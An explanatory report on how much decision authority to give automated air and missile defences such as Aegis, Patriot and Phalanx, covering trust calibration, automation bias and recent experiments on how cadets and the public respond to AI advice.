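# Human and AI authority to fire in fast or ambiguous military engagements: how much to trust the machine

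## Automated defences and the decision to fire

An automated countermeasure is a weapon that can detect, track and attack an incoming threat with little or no human input. Warships carry them against anti-ship missiles, armies use them to guard bases and cities against ballistic missiles, and some tanks carry small ones against rockets. They exist because a modern weapon can arrive before a crew has worked out what it is. The same speed makes mistakes hard to catch, and both the machines and the people in charge of them have fired on friendly and civilian aircraft. Armed forces therefore have to determine who holds decision authority, which is the power to decide whether a weapon fires, as distinct from the power to advise on the shot or to stop it.

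The problem is much older than modern artificial intelligence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces automation in American air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack from the air (CNAS 2021). SAGE, the continental defence network of the late 1950s, combined reports from scattered radars, plotted the aircraft automatically and showed its operators which defences were within range, but the operators gave the order to attack.

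Missiles pushed automation further. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how gun crews had filled the sky with shells and fired on whatever threatened them. Missiles cost too much for that, so commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. They also had to coordinate those shots with friendly fighters in the same airspace. Computers took over the record-keeping, then began recommending which unit should fire at which target.

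### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up a small object 27 kilometres away, low over the water and closing at 300 metres per second. If it is a missile aimed at the ship, it will hit in 90 seconds. The crew's decision window runs from when they recognise a possible threat to the last moment when defence can still work. It is shorter than 90 seconds because an interceptor needs time to fly out and the ship may need a second shot. A US military specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the work that follows into detection; tracking and identification; threat evaluation and pairing threats with weapons; engagement; and assessment.

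Detection means separating a real object from the radar clutter caused by waves, rain and birds. Software does this continuously across the whole sky. A person can watch a screen, stand lookout or adjust the radar's sensitivity, but gets tired and can attend to only a few contacts at once.

To track the object, the system joins successive radar returns into one track with a course, speed and height. Sailors once did this by hand on plotting boards. Computers do it far faster, though they can confuse two objects whose paths cross. An operator who has been watching the display may notice that a track has jumped from one object to the other.

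Identification is harder, because radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but neither shows whose it is. A computer can compare speed, height and radio emissions with stored rules and attach a label. People can go beyond those rules by calling the aircraft on a civil radio frequency, checking an airline timetable, or remembering that a friendly helicopter took off ten minutes earlier. Hawley and colleagues attribute the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in the two Gulf wars to errors in classifying tracks.

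Software can calculate when each threat will arrive, rank the threats and match each with a weapon. It can then leave the decision to fire to an officer, or fire once a track meets conditions that people set beforehand. The Navy calls these conditions doctrine, and *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes a function that lets operators enter it by hand to select the system's automatic reactions. People may therefore exercise their judgement hours before an engagement, by setting a rule for a kind of target, without anyone judging the particular object that later appears.

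Firing is mostly mechanical. Machines aim and guide far better than people do at these speeds, and the human part may be limited to one key or button. The last step is assessment, when the radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still coming, and the system or the crew decides whether to shoot again.

### Systems in service

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a warship's last layer of defence. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only deployed close-in weapon that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. It sorts contacts largely by their speed and whether they are heading for the ship, and the Navy's list of functions does not include identification as a separate step.

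Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system designed to work "from detection to kill", with a radar that detects and tracks targets automatically and can follow more than 100. Aegis can complete an engagement, including firing, under doctrine that the crew has entered, or it can leave the firing to a person.

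The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile battery used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It automatically tracks, classifies and ranks threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator orders each engagement, while in automatic mode, which crews used against Iraqi ballistic missiles, the system fires and the operator monitors it.

An active protection system does the same job for a single vehicle. Israel's Trophy, which equips Israeli and some American tanks, uses small radars to spot an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit, and fires a burst of pellets to break it up. A rocket launched from 100 metres away arrives in well under a second, so every step from detection to firing has to be automatic. The crew's choice is whether to switch the system on.

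Most automated defences run on old-fashioned software. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out in a 2026 paper that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from training data, and their behaviour is hard to predict when conditions differ from that data. So far the best-known military use of machine learning has been in decision-support systems, which identify, rank or recommend but leave the decision to a person. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage.

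### In the loop and on the loop

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced the technology is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still handle other tasks itself, such as finding and identifying possible targets, ranking them and timing the shot. An operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a group, but not every aircraft of a given model.

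Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Each category has its own approval requirements.

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary from the Pentagon's. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human "in the loop", operator-supervised ones to a human "on the loop", and full autonomy to a human "out of the loop". Shortly before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that Pentagon policy did not require a "human in the loop" and never used the phrase. The word "autonomous" also causes confusion, because the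 Pentagon applies it to a supervised gun like Phalanx in its automatic mode, while many people use it only for weapons that nobody is watching.

A weapon can also move from one category to another. A Patriot battery changes from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised when its operator switches modes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, who can intervene while the drone carries out the whole mission. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Both accounts describe the same hardware but differ in the procedure its users follow.

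### Advising, approving and vetoing

That difference in procedure matters most when the person does nothing. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator. At level four the computer suggests an action. At level five it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves. At level six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

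Suppose an urgent radio call distracts the destroyer's responsible officer for the 20 seconds that matter. At level four nothing fires, because the computer only advises and the officer would have had to choose a weapon and order the attack. At level five nothing fires either, although a single press would have been enough. At level six the missile launches. The officer has the same screen and the same chance to think in all three cases, but the levels differ in what happens without a response. A person whose approval is necessary holds decision authority, and nothing fires until they give it. A person with only a veto can stop a decision that the machine will otherwise carry out.

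*Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, describes ship self-defence software with a setting that determines whether operators or the software decides to fire. The software combines radar tracks, intercepted radio signals and identification replies, then either recommends that operators engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons.

A single scale from manual to automatic cannot show that a system is highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers can set the degree of automation separately for each. They rated THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, as highly automated for the first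 three functions but not for the last, where a person kept control over carrying out the engagement. In SAGE, by contrast, plotting was automatic and people made the decisions.

The model helps show where a person has influence over the decision. If software gathers the data, analyses it and presents a track already marked "hostile missile", the officer who approves the shot has formal authority but may have little independent evidence on which to refuse. The model is weaker at predicting how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who research human factors (how people work with machines), agree with critics that such models may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in real control rooms.

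### Evidence of identity and intent

A person or a machine deciding whether to fire uses much the same evidence. Some of it comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship transmits a radio challenge and a transponder on the aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. Military versions encrypt the exchange, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. IFF cannot identify a foe. An aircraft may fail to reply because it is hostile, but also because its transponder is broken or switched off, it carries the wrong codes for the day, or its own wing blocks the antenna. Airliners carry civil transponders that reply with a four-digit code and usually a height. Military aircraft can send the same kind of reply, so this suggests, but does not prove, that an aircraft is civilian.

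Tactical data links let units share information. On Link 16, which NATO forces commonly use, ships, aircraft and ground batteries broadcast their own positions and the tracks they hold, each with a number and an identity. A destroyer can learn about an aircraft that its own radar cannot see, or find that an unknown contact is a friend reporting its position. The link can also spread errors. For example, two units may report one aircraft under two numbers, or one ship's wrong label may appear on every other ship's display, where it can look like confirmation.

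Even after correctly identifying a target, forces may still need grounds to fire under their rules of engagement, the orders that state when they may use force. The standing American rules let a unit fire in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" need not mean instantaneous, so a commander does not have to wait for the first hit. When a higher authority has declared an enemy force hostile, as in open war, identification alone is enough.

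Sensors can often record a hostile act, such as a missile launch, but hostile intent is a conclusion about what someone is about to do. A ship's crew may know that an aircraft is descending toward them and has not answered their radio calls. The aircraft could be attacking, or it could be an airliner approaching a nearby airport with its pilots tuned to another frequency. In this report, a situation is ambiguous when the available evidence fits both a hostile and a harmless explanation.

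### The wrong shot and the missed threat

A defence can make two kinds of error. A wrong shot is an attack on a friendly, civilian or otherwise harmless object, and a missed threat is a real attack that the defence does not engage in time. Either can kill hundreds of people, and with the sensors and time available, reducing one usually increases the other. A crew that requires stronger evidence before it fires will spare more airliners but let more missiles through. The choice between requiring an officer's approval and giving the officer only a veto involves the same trade-off. If the officer is distracted, a system that needs approval will not fire at an incoming missile, while one that fires unless vetoed will shoot down an airliner it has mistaken for a threat.

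The Department of Defense's directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, which rules out avoiding wrong shots by never firing. The acceptable number depends on how much harm a missed threat would do and how likely a real attack is, and both vary from one contact to the next.

Waiting can reduce the risk of both errors for a while, because ten more seconds may bring an IFF reply or a change of course that clears up the doubt. But in those ten seconds the object also gets three kilometres closer to the destroyer, and once the decision window has closed, it is too late to save the ship even with better information.

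## What it means to trust an automated system the right amount

An officer with 20 seconds left to decide whether to fire cannot check everything the combat system reports, and has to trust some of it. Researchers have studied people's trust in machines since the 1970s, mostly in factories, cockpits and laboratories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that work and defined trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Reliance is how the operator then acts, whether by following the system, checking it or overriding it. Trustworthiness is how well the system can actually do the job in the conditions it faces.

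Engineers can make a system more trustworthy, but that does not guarantee that operators will trust it. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI, stresses that trust also depends on the operator's personality, past experience and situation. Two crews with identical equipment may therefore trust it very differently.

Lee and See use a model from social psychology to connect trust to reliance. Beliefs shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Suppose the destroyer's officer has seen false missile tracks on the screen twice this week. The officer believes the tracker has a fault, distrusts it, and intends to confirm any new track with a second ship before firing. Then a fast track appears with 12 seconds of the decision window left. If the second ship does not answer in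 time and the officer fires, an observer would record complete reliance on the tracker, even though the officer has almost no trust in it.

An officer may trust the automatic mode but be too busy to switch it on, or may overrule it because they trust their own judgement more. In experiments that Lee and See review, operators tended to use manual control when they were confident in themselves and doubted the machine, and automatic control when they doubted themselves.

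Reliance is poor evidence of trust, and it can be hard to observe. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies decisions by what the person first thought, what the system advised and what the person finally did. If an operator correctly takes an aircraft for an airliner but changes their mind when the system labels it hostile, they have relied too much on the system. If they keep to a wrong first judgement when the system is right, they have relied too much on themselves. When the operator and the system agree from the start, the outcome does not show whether the operator relied on the system. An operator who sees the system's label at the same time as the track may never form a first judgement to compare.

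### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, operators base their trust in an automated system on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does and has done, including its hits, misses and false tracks. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the crew is using it for that.

An officer who knows only the Phalanx gun's performance, for example that it has shot down every target in live-fire exercises, might trust it just as much beside a busy airfield as on the open sea. An officer who also knows its process, which sorts contacts largely by speed and heading, can see that a fast friendly aircraft flying towards the ship might meet the same conditions as a missile. Knowing its purpose, which is to stop missiles that have got past every other defence, gives the officer another reason for caution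 when the ship is in port.

Trust based only on a system's record, its process or its purpose tends to be fragile. If a crew trusts a system purely for its record, one bad failure removes the whole basis for that trust, whereas a crew that understands the process can ask whether the failure is likely to recur. People also learn these things in different orders. Friends usually learn to trust each other through experience first, but a crew with new equipment has a manual before it has a record. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of what a system was for began with high trust based on purpose alone.

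### How closely trust fits the system

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability, and it is one of their three measures of how well trust fits a system. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A crew might rate its trust at 75 out of 100 when the system is right 99% of the time, and at 70 when it is right 59% of the time. That crew has noticed the difference but hardly adjusted its trust.

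Specificity is how narrowly a person's trust applies to a particular function or moment. An officer with high functional specificity might trust the radar to follow an aircraft but doubt the software's label for that aircraft. An officer with high temporal specificity would trust the system less as the ship left open water for a crowded strait, and more again on the other side.

People manage functional specificity fairly well, at least in the laboratory. In studies of simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Adjusting to the moment is harder, because trust lags behind events. Lee and See report that a fault has its largest effect on trust at once and smaller effects for some time afterwards, and that trust recovers slowly after a repair. A first-order differential equation describes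 the pattern. In its simplest form, with *T* for trust, *C* for capability on the same scale and τ for a time constant,

d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*) / τ

so that after a sudden change in capability, the fraction of the gap still left after time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. If τ were ten minutes for the destroyer's crew, 86% of the gap would remain 90 seconds after jamming had degraded the radar, and by then the missile would have hit. An operator who understands the process does not have to wait for trust to drift down, because a jamming warning is a reason to lower it before the first error appears.

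### Routine and cluttered tracks

An invented example shows the value of specificity. A system labels tracks as hostile or harmless. Nine in ten tracks are routine, and it labels 99% of those correctly. The rest are cluttered by crossing aircraft, bad weather or jamming, and it labels only 59% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. An operator working from the raw radar picture and radio calls is right 80% of the time on either kind of track.

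| How the operator decides | Routine tracks | Cluttered tracks | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 99% | 59% | 95.0% |
| Always uses own judgement | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| Follows the system on routine tracks only | 99% | 80% | 97.1% |
| Follows the system on nine tracks in ten, chosen at random | 97.1% | 61.1% | 93.5% |

An operator who knows only the system's average accuracy will compare its 95% with their own 80% and follow it every time. But on cluttered tracks the system is right only 59% of the time, compared with the operator's 80%. If the operator follows the system on routine tracks and their own judgment on cluttered ones, errors fall from 50 to 29 in every 1,000 tracks.

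The operator who chooses at random follows the system as often as the one who follows it on routine tracks, but does worse than one who always follows it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides the error into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell which cases the system is better at. In this example, the operator who always follows the system loses 2.1 percentage points, all of it reliance loss. The operator who chooses at random follows it the right amount overall, so the 3.6 points lost are all discrimination loss.

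Most operators would fall somewhere between perfect recognition and none. Let *h* be the share of cluttered tracks that the operator recognises, and *f* the share of routine tracks that the operator mistakes for cluttered ones. Taking over a cluttered track raises the chance of a correct answer by 21 points, and taking over a routine one lowers it by 19. Routine tracks are nine times as common, so overall accuracy, in per cent, is

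95 + 2.1*h* − 17.1*f*

Even an operator who spots every cluttered track loses the whole gain by doubting slightly more than 12% of the routine ones. An operator who cannot tell the two apart doubts both at the same rate (*h* = *f*), and any increase in that rate makes the result worse.

An operator should therefore base trust on how accurate the system is in present conditions, and use its average accuracy only when there is no way to tell what those conditions are. Published accuracy figures can make this harder. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told were accurate or had seen perform accurately. A crew told that its system is "95% accurate" may rely on it more even in clutter, where less reliance is warranted.

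The example favors the operator by assuming 80% accuracy in clutter, but a person looking at the same confused radar returns may do no better than the software. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review, cites work showing that calibrating trust makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly in the same cases. It also reports conflicting experimental results on whether better calibration improves performance by itself. In clutter, the operator is helped by evidence the software lacks, such as an answer on the radio. The National Academies add that following a weaker system can be sensible if it frees attention for something more important. A crew dealing with a confirmed missile may reasonably leave distant traffic to software that is slightly worse at labelling it than they are. The table also counts every error equally, although shooting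 down an airliner and letting a missile through rarely do the same harm.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms for how people and organisations handle automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, such as following the system on cluttered tracks in the example. Disuse is under-use, such as ignoring the system on routine tracks. Abuse is designers and managers automating functions without enough regard for the effect on human performance, and leaving the operator with whatever remains. A navy would be doing this if it automated everything from detection to firing, then told one officer to watch for the rare mistake while handling three radio circuits.

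Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. The officer with three radio circuits may let the system run unchecked, or may switch it off because its interruptions are unbearable. Retraining that officer would not remove the cause.

Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the real event is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of missiles and goes off for only 1% of harmless tracks. If one track in 1,000 is a missile, 100,000 tracks will include 100 missiles and produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About nine alarms in ten are false, even though both error rates are only 1%. A crew that stops responding is right that most alarms are false, but it will also ignore the 99 true ones.

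### Automation bias and complacency

Complacency is a failure to keep checking a system that usually works, typically because other tasks compete for attention. An officer who has not looked at the raw radar picture all week is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias shows only in the operator's decisions. It produces errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong automated advice, such as by firing on a wrong label, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, such as by holding fire when no alarm has sounded.

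Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought together research on complacency and research on bias, which had mostly been treated as separate problems. They concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. How often they occur has to be measured in experiments.

People can rely too much on an automated system even when they are paying attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. Suppose the system labels an aircraft hostile while a timetable beside the officer shows an airliner due on that route. In the weak form, the officer follows the label without looking at the timetable. In the strong form, the officer reads the timetable and follows the label anyway. The paper associates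 the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference to a machine that the operator treats as the higher authority. Following the system against contrary evidence can be right, since a timetable can be wrong. It is biased when the officer gives the label more weight than the system's reliability in those conditions justifies.

Both forms of automation bias require contrary evidence that the operator could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if the operator had only the wrong label to go on, or had no chance to look further because of an unreasonable workload. They apply this to Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets during the war in Gaza. Reports described analysts approving targets after a few seconds' scrutiny, and some writers called this automation bias. Jovchevski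 and colleagues argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system.

Automation bias is hard to separate from a lack of time to check, because time pressure and workload also make the bias more likely. The distinction still affects what an investigator should recommend after a wrong shot. If a check takes 30 seconds and the procedure allows five, the procedure is at fault, and telling officers to be more sceptical will not help.

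### Algorithm aversion and justified doubt

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast close enough to the truth. Across five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

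Refusing automated advice is aversion only if the advice deserves to be followed. In the example, an operator who overrules the system on cluttered tracks is right to do so, though an observer who knew only the 95% average would call it aversion. A fair test compares the person and the system on the same kind of track, over more than one mistake.

Dietvorst and colleagues could make that comparison because they drew the students for the practice and paid forecasts from the same pool. A participant who had seen the model outperform in practice therefore had good reason to expect it to do so again. A crew that sees its first false missile track after a software update, or on entering new waters, can't rely on the system's past performance in the same way. The error may be the first sign that conditions have changed, so the crew is justified in doubting the system's identifications until someone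 finds the cause. Doubting the radar's tracking because the identification software failed would be harder to defend.

In *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study of military uses, Mayer (2023) describes operators who at first expect a machine to work perfectly and, once it errs, trust it less than it deserves. Encouraging them to trust the machine more would correct the second mistake but worsen the first. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) rejects high trust as the goal, noting that a person who trusts a system too much can perform worse with it than either would alone. A better aim is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

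### Objections to calibration as an aim

Calibrating trust seems to require knowing how reliable the system is, and in a new war that may be unknown. Conditions may shift away from those in a machine-learning system's training data, which the National Academies call "concept drift", or an older system may encounter something in the sky that the people who wrote its rules didn't anticipate.

A crew with no performance record for its system still has the other two bases of trust. It can ask what the system's method assumes and whether those assumptions hold in the current engagement. It can also rely on the system for some functions and not others, for instance by letting the software track and rank contacts while people decide which are hostile. These steps don't produce a numerical estimate of reliability, and the crew may have to act on a rough guess. But the operator's own accuracy in a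 new war is just as uncertain, so deciding without the system does not remove the uncertainty.

An enemy can deliberately change how reliable an automated system is. Konaev and colleagues describe an image-recognition program that mistook a turtle for a gun after researchers altered pixels in ways no person could see. Air defences also face cruder tricks, such as jamming, decoys and aircraft that fly like airliners. If an enemy learns that a crew doubts its system only in visible clutter, it will try to deceive the system on tracks that look routine. Checking for known signs of trouble will not catch a deception that shows none of them. The crew then needs a second source of information that the same trick cannot fool. Without one, its trust in the system may be badly misplaced and no one may notice. This is only a partial answer to the problem, though human judgement is vulnerable too, since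 people also fall for decoys.

Real attacks are rare, so operators have little evidence of how reliably a system handles them. If a system has handled 20 attacks without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 error-free cases under comparable conditions, and no crew will see that many missile attacks. Years of patrols produce plenty of harmless tracks, from which a crew can learn how often the system mislabels an airliner but hardly anything about how often it misses a missile.

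Lee and See point out that an operator who distrusts a system and so does not use it learns little about it, which gives trust no chance to grow. People can check software that gathers information, such as a tool that marks possible targets, against the raw data without relying on it, but they cannot observe how well a machine carries out an action unless they let it act. A crew can therefore build well-founded trust in tracking and labelling during ordinary patrols, while its trust in automatic firing depends largely on trials and simulations, which still allow calibration but leave more doubt.

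Some critics think "trust" is the wrong word. Mayer discusses an article by Heather Roff and David Danks, who question the choice between treating an autonomous weapon as a tool and treating it as a moral agent. Reliable and predictable behaviour is enough to trust a tool, but trusting a moral agent, which has values and preferences, demands much more. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions and so cannot be loyal or kind, qualities that are central to trust between people. They argue, however, that designers build a machine for a purpose, so it reflects their intentions.

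The case for calibration depends little on the word "trust". Replacing it with "the operator's estimate of how reliable the system is here and now" leaves the arithmetic of routine and cluttered tracks unchanged. The part of trust that concerns purpose becomes trust in the people who designed the system, wrote its rules and ordered its use, who can be loyal or careless. The critics have a stronger case about the effect of the language. Mayer notes that human-like features, such as a natural speaking voice, can lead operators to overtrust a machine, and the US military's talk of "trusted partners" may have the same effect.

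## How people rely on automated advice in experiments

Experimenters can test whether operators rely on a system too much or too little by deciding beforehand which advice will be wrong and counting who follows it, which accident investigators cannot do. Few of these experiments involved military decisions until about 2023. Since then, several research groups have tested officer cadets, serving soldiers and the public, with mixed results.

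### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The researchers took the public answers from an earlier survey in nine countries, keeping only those from people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told each time whether they were right. In ten test rounds, they then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft from a picture that partly or wholly hid these features. In about eight of every nine rounds, they received a recommendation from a "team member" after answering and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random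 whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for a participant to check the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

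Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether they were told the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference (6.5% against 6.1%). Among the public, neither the adviser's testing status nor its identity made a significant difference. Overall rates of changing answers are about twice as high in the paper's summary tables as in its text, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

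Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In service, that would be right if systems with more testing really are more accurate. In the experiment, the description was no guide to accuracy, because a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one. Officers who rely on claims about testing therefore need those claims to be true.

### What the percentages count

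Later in the paper, Kahn and colleagues give a second pair of figures for following wrong advice: 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These come from a regression, a statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, and covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The first pair appears to cover every easier trial with AI advice, right or wrong. Those percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, close to the 524 and 1,560 or so easier trials with advice that the design should have produced. Trials with correct advice give no chance to follow wrong advice, so leaving them out roughly doubles the rate. The table shows the effect, assuming exactly half the advice was wrong.

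| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Received correct advice and kept their answer | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of trials with correct advice | 89% | 90% |

The last row has a more serious problem: it implausibly suggests that both groups turned down correct advice nine times in ten. The study probably counts advice as followed only when a person changes an answer. Participants who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then received the same answer from the AI, had nothing to change and appear to have been counted as averse. An example screen in the paper's appendix shows an analyst calling an aircraft friendly and a reminder that the participant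 had called it friendly too. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in a first answer.

Practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of their 258 trials with correct advice, and they corrected 29 of them. The public would have started wrong in about 382 of 796 trials and corrected 78. On that assumption, cadets rejected useful advice about half the time and the public about 80% of the time. The timed rounds were probably harder than practice, which would raise the cadets' rejection rate. Still, the published percentages cannot support the conclusion that the two groups were equally averse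 to advice.

The public's poor scores also make its automation bias look more reasonable, because someone who is guessing does no worse, on average, by following advice that is at least as accurate as a coin toss. But the gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, so skill at the task, as measured by five pictures, does not fully explain it.

It is unclear what makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 against the public's 0.25 on an index from 0 to 1, but in the regression this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but say they cannot prove it. The experiment does not support the headline of Defense One's article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, because the researchers compared two existing groups and did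 not train anyone. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The groups differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were in everyday use. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That defends the first answers well, but it is less convincing for the decision to accept an AI's correction. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small course bonus, and the typical cadet finished in 12 minutes. Participants were in no danger, and their mistakes had no consequences.

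The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Participants could not revise an answer unless they had received advice, so the researchers could not measure how often people fail to act because a system gave no alert.

### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to a public sample of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. Their index of AI background combined a short quiz with questions about people's familiarity with AI and use of it.

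The results followed that curve. The estimated chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background. It rose to a peak of 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% at the top of the index. The estimates at the upper end are based on few people, because three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1.

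Although the paper's title refers to automation bias, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. A rise from 20% to 25% could mean more mistakes, more corrections or both. A separate analysis comes closer to measuring good judgement by comparing changes that corrected an error with those that introduced one, among respondents who had done badly in practice. About half of these changes were corrections among people with little AI background, roughly what indiscriminate switching would produce, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Experience may therefore help people tell good advice from bad even when it makes them no more willing to take advice overall.

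People also took their own performance into account. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. It is sensible for people to rely more on help when they are bad at a task, so counting every change of answer as bias would mislabel this behaviour.

### Decisions to use force

Nothing happens when a survey participant identifies an aircraft, but a crew's identification may lead to a launch. People seem to treat machine advice differently when a decision would kill someone.

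*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

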